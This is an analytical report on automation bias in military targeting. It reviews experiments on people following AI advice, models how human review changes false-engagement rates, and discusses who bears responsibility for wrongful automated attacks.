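The 702 civilians came from a larger experiment with the same aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, and measured how often people changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

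People with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

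The switching rates alone cannot support all of these conclusions. A change of answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate could mean more bias or more useful corrections. The best-informed group also switched less often than the group the researchers call averse, so a low rate could reflect either good judgement or aversion.

Among people who did badly in practice, AI advice changed some answers for better or worse. About half of these changes were improvements for people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge helps people choose which advice to follow. However, few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

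People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time when advised by AI, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Harder pictures raised switching by about three percentage points. People with perfect scores followed the fully trained human analyst most, changing their answer about 24% of the time. This does not fit the idea that people defer to machines simply because they are machines.

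### Simulated decisions to kill

People changed their minds far more often in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 135 students worked with a humanlike robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The second involved 423 people online.

Before the trials, participants saw images of children and of the damage done by a drone strike, and a robot told them that it could make mistakes. In each of the 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, with a tick marking enemies and a tilde marking civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

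| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The fall in accuracy applies to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, the students' accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, assuming they started out equally accurate in both halves.

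A machine without a face or voice had almost the same effect as a humanlike robot. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements when the machine showed its verdict in a text box, as a military display might, and in 67.9% when the advice came from the humanlike robot.

The participants' uncertainty explains much of the result. The students who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, it was reasonable to change an answer they were unsure of, but they were wrong to believe the robot was good at the task without having seen any evidence of it.

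These participants also couldn't check the advice, because the picture gave no clue to what the symbol had been once it disappeared. The cadets' easier pictures showed at least part of every feature they needed. An officer who sees only the word "hostile" is in much the same position as the students with the robot, while an operator who can read a track's speed and height is closer to the cadets. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results, although the robot may also have influenced people by arguing with those who disagreed and thanking those who changed their minds.

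Participants were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so wrong advice to spare a target had more influence than wrong advice to attack it. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants faced no danger. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it may show the opposite tendency.

People seem more reluctant to let a machine settle a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, participants received ethical advice from either a robot or a human. Several participants advised by the robot doubted that it understood morality at all, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in that group reported following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. These are self-reports, and people may be influenced by advice without realizing it. Still,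 an officer could plausibly question a machine's view on whether an attack is justified while accepting its view on what the target is. Most of the documented false engagements stemmed from mistakes about what the target was.

Bad advice from a machine can also affect people after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes three experiments in which people did a classification task with help from an AI that made a systematic error. In the third, those who had used the AI kept making the same error at the same rate when they worked alone, and extended it to ambiguous cases. The researchers think that participants had learned a new rule from the AI. If this happens in a targeting cell, an analyst who has worked with a system for months may be a poor independent check on it, even when working without it.

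### Watching a machine that is usually right

In the experiments described so far, participants had to answer in every round. A supervisor of an automatic system may watch for hours without having to act, and then have seconds to notice that something is wrong.

Errors are harder for people to catch when the machine is usually right. After 500 correct labels, checking the next one seems a waste of effort, and the operator's attention drifts to other work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore reduce both its errors and the share of them that people catch. The number of errors people miss may still fall, but by a smaller proportion than the number the machine makes.

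Imperfect automation also affects professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they detected conflicts sooner and more accurately than without it. When it was imperfect, their performance got significantly worse. There was weak evidence that conflicts the aid missed did more harm than false alarms, plausibly because a false alarm at least prompts the controller to look. The cadet experiment could not detect errors caused by missed warnings, because its participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

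Partly automated cars are a civilian parallel because the driver must watch the road while the car steers. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed evidence. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some found that mental workload worsened, while others found levels similar to manual driving.

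A supervisor who notices a problem still has to catch up on the situation before acting. An air-defence operator, for example, has to work out where each aircraft is, which ones have answered IFF and what the computer is about to do. Someone who has been identifying tracks by hand already knows most of this. If catching up takes ten seconds and the veto window is nine, the supervisor cannot veto in time.

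Leaving people one necessary job may keep them more alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots did a simulated task manually, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made more tracking errors when working manually than with either form of automation. They responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which the researchers took as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. But the faster responses do not show that pilots would have recognised a wrongly identified target, because the computer identified the targets.

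### The lumberjack effect and its critics

Many researchers expect that the more a machine helps when it works, the more harm it does when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea with a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or if it did more within a stage.

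For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared this with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell with every step. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on in the system and its surroundings.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
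|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation helped with routine work but hurt performance when people suddenly had to take over, though results varied considerably between experiments. Situation awareness improved with more automation in two experiments and did not change in four.

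The most striking results came from the six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In a targeting system, this is roughly the step from labelling a track to recommending that the crew fire at it. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But the −0.90 is only suggestive, because just two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two members of the meta-analysis team had worked on both.

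Machines can also fail without breaking down. In most of the experiments behind the −0.34, the automation stopped and people had to do the job by hand, but they at least had the chance to learn that it had stopped. The Patriot crews of 2003 had computers that kept working and mislabeled a friendly jet. The meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as part of situation awareness, where the average effect was weaker.

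Critics doubt that any of this applies to experts doing complicated jobs. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scope simulator, with operating procedures automated to four different degrees. With more automation, situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction, and the crews handled failures no worse. In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so experiments on one cannot be expected to predict performance with the other.

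Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed while the computer aid kept working, and an aid that helps crews deal with faults should not make them worse at it. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition also had only eight crews, which might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more "out of the loop" with more automation.

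The reply is convincing about the valve. A Patriot crew has the equivalent of a faulty aid, and the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about that. But Wickens and colleagues are defending their own work, and they concede that in 2013 few data existed on real operators in realistic settings. The air traffic controllers' results fit their position better, because the participants were professionals and the aid itself was imperfect. For now, it is reasonable to expect some lumberjack effect among military crews without estimating its size.

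### From students and still pictures to crews in combat

West Point cadets are reasonable participants because they become second lieutenants, and young lieutenants supervise air-defence consoles. But these cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and none had trained for months on the system advising them. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services and people in mid-career, whose habits may differ.

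Participants in the aircraft task judged still pictures and could not ask for another view, wait for the track to change or call another unit, as crews in combat sometimes can. Such options saved lives in 2003, when the officers of one Patriot battery used their extra time to examine the flight data and held fire. But participants also had only one picture to judge, while a crew in combat may have to fight gunboats or read fuel warnings at the same time. Experiments of this kind may therefore underestimate how well people check advice when they have time, and overestimate how well they check it when several things happen at once.

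The experiments also did not reproduce the fear felt in combat. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. They meant it to make people feel that lives depended on the decision, and participants reported taking it seriously. But unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, no participant in any of these experiments thought that holding fire might get them killed.

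The experiments also differ from real use in the machine's error rate. In the experiments on aircraft and drone strikes, the advice was no better than chance. A system that unreliable would not stay in service, and people who had seen it fail so often would learn to ignore it. An operator whose system is wrong once in a thousand times gets little practice at spotting errors and has good reason to trust the next label. The experiments could therefore understate how much people would rely on a reliable system. They could also overstate reliance on a system with known faults, such as the Patriot, whose displays showed hundreds of false missiles in Iraq. The crews did not fire at most of them.

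Crews also work in teams, whereas almost all of the participants worked alone. A colleague can catch a mistake, as the lawyer on the Gettysburg's strike group did, though too late to save the first jet, but can also repeat the machine's mistake and make it sound like independent confirmation. Operators may also follow wrong advice without any bias of their own if standing orders tell them to accept the computer's label when time is short. Kahn and colleagues would blame the commanders who wrote those orders.

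The direction of the main effects should carry over to combat better than their size. In student laboratories and in surveys across nine countries, people relied more on advice when they were unsure of their own answer, and combat gives crews many reasons to be unsure. The 8% and 18% from the aircraft task are much less likely to hold, because they depend on how hard the pictures were, how the researchers described the adviser and how often it was wrong.

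The Army's operational tests of Patriot resemble combat more closely than the experiments on cadets and students, because trained soldiers sit at real consoles and face simulated attacks. Hawley still saw errors like those of 2003 in these tests. If the Army published how many wrong labels each crew saw and how many it overruled, outsiders could compare the soldiers with the cadets and students.

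## How much human review changes the error rate

A reviewer's effect depends on how often they accept the machine's advice, how often the machine is wrong and how many objects it watches. For engagement recommendation, a simple model combines these:

false engagements = friendly objects × false-hostile rate × chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation

correct engagements = hostile objects × hit rate × chance that the reviewer accepts a right recommendation

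"Friendly" here covers everything that is not hostile, including airliners, so the false-hostile rate is the machine's false-alarm rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a system classifies 10,000 friendly objects and 10 hostile ones, with a false-hostile rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 95%. If it fires on every recommendation, it will make on average 10 false engagements and 9.5 correct ones. A reviewer who accepts 18% of wrong recommendations and 80% of right ones reduces these to 1.8 false and 7.6 correct, so the share of engagements that are false falls from 51% to 19%. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation, the share stays at 51%, even though a human approves every shot.

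The rates in this illustration are invented, except for the 18%, which is the rate at which young civilians followed wrong AI advice in the aircraft experiment. It is unrelated to Patriot's 18% share of false engagements in Iraq. If reviewers instead followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, as Kahn and colleagues found among West Point cadets, 0.8 false engagements would remain.

The reviewer in this model can only cancel shots, so any attacker that the machine does not flag gets through. A crew that is also allowed to fire at unflagged tracks could stop some of these attackers, but it would also make its own mistakes, as the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg did.

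*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as the task of detecting wrong outputs. This reviewer detects 82% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly flags 20% of the right ones. An army could also reduce false engagements without a reviewer, by raising the machine's threshold. If the machine's scores for friendly and hostile objects follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that leaves 7.6 correct engagements would leave about 0.3 false ones, compared with 1.8 with the reviewer.

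That assumption makes the machine look better than it is. A friendly jet that flies like a missile may score above any usable threshold, and a reviewer would need other evidence, such as a flight plan, to catch the mistake. Reviewers are most useful in these cases, provided they have that evidence.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer also find that a person often contributes little to the results of a weapon system that classifies and engages targets, even when the person has major functions. They estimate this contribution using information theory, with a model that ignores time and assumes that the abilities of both person and machine are known and constant. In two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the model's predictions correlated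 strongly with people's actual contributions, except among those who were poor at the task and relied too little on a machine that was better at it.

### Shared evidence and too little time

Multiplying the rates assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any of the machine's mistakes. That fails when both rely on the same faulty track. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a paper on organisations that combine people and AI agents, includes a simple way to model shared errors: with some probability a group of agents all make the same error, and otherwise each errs independently. A similar approach works here. Let s be the share of wrong recommendations for which the reviewer sees only the machine's faulty evidence and therefore accepts them. Then:

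chance of accepting a wrong recommendation = s + (1 − s) × 18%

If s is 50%, the reviewer accepts 59% of wrong recommendations. A second reviewer with the same evidence adds little protection. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in AI code review, two checkers with the same blind spots together miss about as much as one alone. In the F/A-18 shootdown, several batteries and a command centre all saw the same false missile.

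Time pressure has a different effect, which depends on what happens to recommendations that nobody has time to read. The table assumes that half of all recommendations go unread for this reason.

| Situation | False engagements | Correct engagements |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 9.5 |
| One reviewer with independent evidence | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| One reviewer, half of the errors shared | 5.9 | 7.6 |
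| Two reviewers who must both approve, half of the errors shared | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| One reviewer, half of the recommendations approved unread | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| One reviewer, half of the recommendations expire unread | 0.9 | 3.8 |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". This general judgement does not show how quickly a military crew's acceptance rate would rise.

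### The cost of refusing a real warning

In the basic example, the reviewer prevents 8.2 false engagements but lets 1.9 more attackers through. The review therefore does more good than harm unless an attacker that gets through does more than 4.3 times as much damage as a false engagement. If each false engagement would kill the two people in a jet, the review increases total deaths once each additional attacker kills nine or more people. If each false engagement would kill 290 people in an airliner, the break-even point is about 1,250 deaths per attacker.

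A missile that hits a ship or a city can easily kill more than nine people. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition in Iraq in 2003 wanted Patriot to intercept missiles at high altitude partly because it feared chemical warheads.

The balance also depends on the number of attackers. With 1,000 attackers, the same reviewer would still prevent 8.2 false engagements but would refuse 190 correct recommendations.

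A reviewer may also have good reason to check less during a mass attack. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, calculates when checking a draft is worthwhile. In one of its tests, on financial statements, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so checking saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In the targeting example, 51% of recommendations are wrong when there are ten attackers, but only 1% when there are 1,000. Checking and missed errors have very different consequences in targeting, but a crew that has sensibly stopped checking during a mass attack needs to start again when the attack ends.

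### How the denominator changes the result

Ranking the three divisions by their actual records would require error rates with the same denominator. Patriot's two false engagements in 2003 were 18% of its engagements but only 0.005% of coalition sorties. The denominator could also be time on watch. Sixty batteries on duty for 30 days total 43,200 battery-hours, so two false engagements equal one per 21,600 hours, or about two and a half years of continuous watch by one battery.

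Even these totals are uncertain. The Defense Science Board counted up to 62 batteries, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 54. The record of nine missiles hit out of nine also depends on which launches one counts. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 Iraqi launches, though the board found that only nine threatened areas that Patriot protected.

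A ship's automatic gun may be switched on for months and fire only twice. A single mistake would then make half its engagements false but barely raise its hourly error rate. A drone unit that attacks every day could have a smaller share of false engagements but more errors per hour.

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 107 of 615 American casualties, or 17%, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*. But US forces inflicted at least 20,000 casualties on the enemy, so friendly fire accounted for only about 0.5% of the casualties they caused. The 17% is high partly because the Iraqis inflicted so few casualties on US forces.

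Studies comparing drones with piloted aircraft have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they counted differently. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes the public summary of a classified study, which found that drone engagements were about ten times as likely as those by piloted aircraft to cause civilian casualties, but that the number of casualties per incident was about the same. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, by the US research organisation CNA, attributes the difference to a failure to address problems in the targeting process other than the aircraft.

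An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, found that casualties per strike from 2014 to 2016 were 33% higher in Iraq and Syria, where most strikes came from piloted aircraft, than in the drone campaigns. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, however, used averages from three monitoring groups and concluded that drone strikes killed far more civilians.

The drones and piloted aircraft may also have had different jobs. A writer at Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, suggests that piloted aircraft might be supporting troops already in a fight while drones carry out "signature strikes", which target people because of their behaviour. People chose the targets for both, so even a perfect comparison would not show the effect of automating that choice.

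### Why the three divisions cannot be ranked

The table gives one recorded figure for each division.

| Division | Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming assistance | About 5% | Share of recorded direct-fire hits that struck friendly forces in US Army training, 1986–1990 |
| Engagement recommendation | About 10% | Share of Lavender's identifications that were wrong, according to Israeli officers |
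| Automatic engagement | 18% | Share of Patriot's engagements in Iraq that were against friendly aircraft |

Errors appear to increase with automation, but the three figures measure different things. The training figure counts simulated hits, mostly by crews who chose their own targets. The Lavender figure counts identifications, whether or not an attack followed, and the Israeli military disputes the officers' account. The Patriot figure counts wartime missile engagements, and a person probably ordered one of the two false ones.

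Armed forces also use each division of labour between humans and machines for different tasks, from hitting a target that a soldier can see to stopping a missile that is seconds away. In the Army's training battles, friendly-fire rates were three times as high in attack as in defence. A difference that large could hide an effect of automation or be mistaken for one. Comparing the modes of a single system has the same problem, because a Patriot crew is more likely to choose automatic mode during a heavy attack.

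There are also too few incidents to compare error rates. If two ways of dividing the work between humans and AI had equal exposure and one led to twice as many false engagements as the other, researchers would need about 70 false engagements in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public record contains only a handful of well-documented false engagements in automatic mode.

Some incidents are hard to assign to any division of work between humans and AI. It is still unclear whether a ground battery or a fighter pilot shot down the three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, does report that Iranian pilots who say they were on the mission also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. A database could also record the shootdowns as either one event or three.

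In December 2026, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. A search of official statements for the old term may miss later cases.

Much of the remaining evidence is classified. DOT&E found deficiencies when Patriot and Aegis queried Mode 5 IFF, but put the details in a classified assessment. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is also classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents.

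### What the fratricide databases contain

*Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) describes the nearest thing to a suitable dataset, a British catalogue of about 2,600 friendly-fire events. Government researchers began it in 1996, drawing mostly on military histories, obituaries and websites because official records were "remarkably poor". Each entry covers the circumstances, causes and casualties, but none of the fields Syms lists shows how much of the work a machine did.

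The catalogue also has far fewer usable events once researchers select the cases they need. Shootings from land at aircraft, the category that Patriot shootings fall into, make up about 4% of the 20th-century events, or roughly 100 at most. Syms warns that fewer than about 30 events may not be enough for statistical analysis.

For British land forces, Syms calculated incidents per unit-day, meaning one battalion-sized unit in combat for one day:

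| Campaign | Incidents | Unit-days | Incidents per unit-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 20 | 242 | 0.08 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 20 | 87 | 0.23 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 46 | 637 | 0.07 |

Syms calls these rates broadly similar to one another and to the rate of about 0.1 in a sample from Normandy in 1944, and concludes that human factors matter more than technology. The evidence for this is weak. The rate in Kuwait was more than three times the rate in Iraq, a difference too large to be due to chance, and the campaigns differed in more than technology. Syms himself points to the pace of operations. Better equipment might have prevented some mistakes while faster fighting caused others.

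Other sources have similar gaps. Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* found that, according to medical records from 20th-century wars, friendly fire caused 10–15% of casualties, although the accepted figure was below 2%. A US Army study summarised by the Federation of American Scientists identified 40 especially serious incidents, in which 30 soldiers were killed, between September 2001 and March 2008, but it covered only the Army. In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the military historian Christopher Lawrence writes that he knows of no definitive study of friendly-fire casualties since the Second World War. None of these sources allows a fair comparison of the three divisions.

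### Data for a fair comparison

A useful dataset would include every track or proposed target, whether or not anyone fired. Without the refusals, nobody can calculate how often reviewers reject wrong advice. For each case, researchers would need to know what the object really was, how the machine labelled it, which mode the system was in, what other evidence the reviewer saw, how long they had to decide and what they decided. They would also need to know the mission and the number of friendly and hostile objects present.

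Armed forces could publish some of this data without revealing how a weapon works. Researchers could estimate how often reviewers accept right and wrong recommendations from four totals for each system and type of mission: right recommendations accepted, right recommendations refused, wrong recommendations accepted and wrong recommendations refused. If they also had the numbers of friendly and hostile objects, they could calculate the machine's error rates.

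Simulators could make the comparison fairer by giving the same crews the same recorded attacks, with the computer's mode assigned at random. At Patriot's 2003 rate of mistakes per sortie, collecting 70 mistakes would take about 1.4 million simulated sorties, so testers would have to include far more broken transponders and false tracks than crews normally meet. These tests would show how often crews accept wrong advice in each mode, but not how often the advice is wrong in real operations. Researchers could estimate how often it is wrong from routine radar recordings, because the computer labels tracks even when nobody fires.

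## Who answers for a wrong engagement

Answering for a wrong engagement can mean explaining the decision, accepting blame, going to prison or paying compensation. These burdens don't always fall on the same people. A state can owe compensation for a death even if nobody deserves punishment, and an officer can owe the relatives an explanation without having done anything wrong.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

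Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can create a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be held responsible for a harm but no one can fairly be. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manual shows who had control. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

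A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The wait isn't necessarily a sign of a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

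Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war. Sparrow considers this the least respect that an army owes its enemies, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why.
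2. The programmers are not responsible if they were careful and warned the buyer of the risks. They could not predict or control what the weapon would learn, and parents do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to launch did not determine which target the weapon chose. The same reasoning covers an operator who only switches it on.
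4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow did not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007. He compared them to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap arises only when a machine chooses its targets for reasons of its own. A drone that stops learning before launch and attacks whatever scores above a threshold is arguably still closer to artillery, because testers can estimate how often it will be wrong even though nobody can predict each of its choices.

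Sparrow's example is also a deliberate atrocity, whereas the known false engagements were mistakes. This matters under the definition in Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), which says there is a responsibility gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Suppose a person with the same radar data as Patriot's computer had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. If the mistake was reasonable, most people would excuse it, so the computer's mistake leaves no gap. A gap is more plausible if a drone hits a clearly marked ambulance in daylight, because a person who did that would bear serious responsibility.

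### Commanders and the risks they choose

The weakest step in the argument concerns the commander. Himmelreich accepts that commanders may not control which target a weapon hits, but argues that they control whether anyone runs the risk. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without the order.

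Suppose a commander sends drones to attack trucks on a road but does not control which vehicle they hit, an army truck or a bread van. The drones will hit one of the two if the commander sends them and neither otherwise. The commander therefore controls whether one of them is hit, and thus controls the risk to the van.

Control in this sense shows who has to explain the attack, but it is little help in judging how much blame they deserve, because even a sensible order creates risks. Himmelreich allows for this, and in his account a responsible person may only have to explain what happened and perhaps apologise.

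*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and argues that the commander can deserve moral blame, because anyone who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make errors. But every weapon can make errors, so the size of the risk has to count too. A commander who expected 0.015 false alarms and got one was probably unlucky, while one who launched expecting four accepted those deaths in advance.

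Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They hold Joseph Kony and his lieutenants responsible for killings by the children their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. They make the same point about an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home, although this adult, unlike Kony, doesn't want anyone killed.

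They do accept a narrower gap, one in blame. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is at fault, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money. For some products, a single failure cannot show whether anyone did wrong. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, they need data on many patients to know whether the drug causes them more often than that.

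A weapon could have a similar limit, such as one false engagement per 450,000 friendly sorties. A shootdown would not prove that the weapon had exceeded the limit, although investigators could still find that a crew or designer had been careless. Someone would also have to justify the limit to the people at risk, who usually have no say in it and may gain nothing from the weapon.

These replies are weaker if the commander had little choice. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who could have decided not to use the weapon. When a missile is ten seconds from a ship, the captain cannot leave the gun switched off without risking the crew. If the captain switches it on and it hits a friendly aircraft, the captain should explain the decision, but much of the responsibility lies with those who sent the ship to sea with no better defence.

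### Sharing responsibility or assigning it in advance

Several people can share the blame for a wrong engagement. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility for what soldiers do and can do the same for autonomous weapons. For example, the general who approved the weapon could answer for its known faults, and the officer who launched it could answer for choosing where and when to use it.

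An armed force could also assign responsibility before an attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care. Commanders would decide beforehand, with time to think, what a weapon may do when events move too fast for a human to decide. A senior officer could go further and agree to answer for anything the weapon does.

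Such an agreement would give relatives someone to question and the officer a strong reason to demand better tests, but it would not give the officer any more control. If a contractor had hidden a fault, it could be fair to expect the officer to resign but not to send the officer to prison.

Another reply is that large organisations already have similar gaps. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a review of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, distinguishes responsibility gaps from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. The school strike in Minab seems to fit that description, because those who kept the database, those who prepared the strike and those who approved it all played a part. Such failures can happen without autonomous weapons, which weakens the claim that autonomy creates a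 new problem but is a poor reason to accept the old one. Software also involves more people, such as those who trained the model and set its threshold.

### How the gap differs between the three divisions

When AI assists only with aiming, a person chose the target, so that person has to explain any mistake in identifying it. A gap in responsibility is plausible only when the machine changes the target, as when a drone hits a bus instead of the truck its pilot marked. Even then, someone chose the setting that let the drone search.

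Under engagement recommendation, a person approves the shot, so there is always someone to blame, but the blame isn't necessarily fair. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot who sees only a computer's friend-or-foe icons is responsible if an icon is wrong. The answer depends on what else the pilot could have checked. A pilot who ignored a friendly radio call is at fault, while one who had three seconds and no other information has done little wrong. In the second case, the people who designed the display or wrote the rule for firing may be more responsible than the pilot.

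Automatic engagement comes closest to the case that worries Matthias and Sparrow, but people still choose the mode, the area and the permitted targets. The responsibility gap is narrow if those people knew the weapon's error rate and roughly how many civilians were nearby. It is wider if nobody measured either, although whoever decided to use the untested weapon is answerable for that decision.

### What makes a wrong attack a war crime

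Criminal guilt is harder to establish than moral blame. The two main treaties on unlawful attacks are Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that a prosecutor must prove a serious violation of the laws of war, a person's part in it and that person's state of mind. The attack must be "wilful" under the protocol and "intentional" under the statute. The table shows how this affects a person who uses a weapon that kills civilians.

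| State of mind | Example | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Programs a drone to attack civilians | Yes |
| Practical certainty | Launches it knowing that it will hit civilians | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knows that the target list is unreliable and attacks without checking | Disputed |
| Negligence | Never thinks to ask how old the target list is | Generally no |
| Accident | Makes every reasonable check and is still wrong | No |

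An officer who approves a machine's recommendation because of an honest mistake usually belongs in one of the last two rows. For example, an officer who believes that a school is a command post does not intend to attack a school. An honest belief can still be careless, and that carelessness may justify dismissal from the service or a charge under national military law, but generally not a conviction for a war crime.

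The dispute over recklessness matters more as machines produce more recommendations. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol counts recklessness as wilful, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. UN investigators concluded that US forces had been reckless before the Minab strike, so whether the strike was a crime could depend on which standard applies. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified either treaty, and any prosecution would most likely have to be in an American court.

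Suppose an officer knows that 10% of a system's labels are wrong. Each target is 90% likely to be correct, so the officer is far from certain that any particular attack will hit a civilian. But if the officer approves 100 targets without further checks, about ten will be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right is about 1 in 38,000. The officer can be almost certain that at least one attack will kill the wrong people without being certain that any particular attack will. A prosecutor who had to prove the case attack by attack would find this knowledge hard to use.

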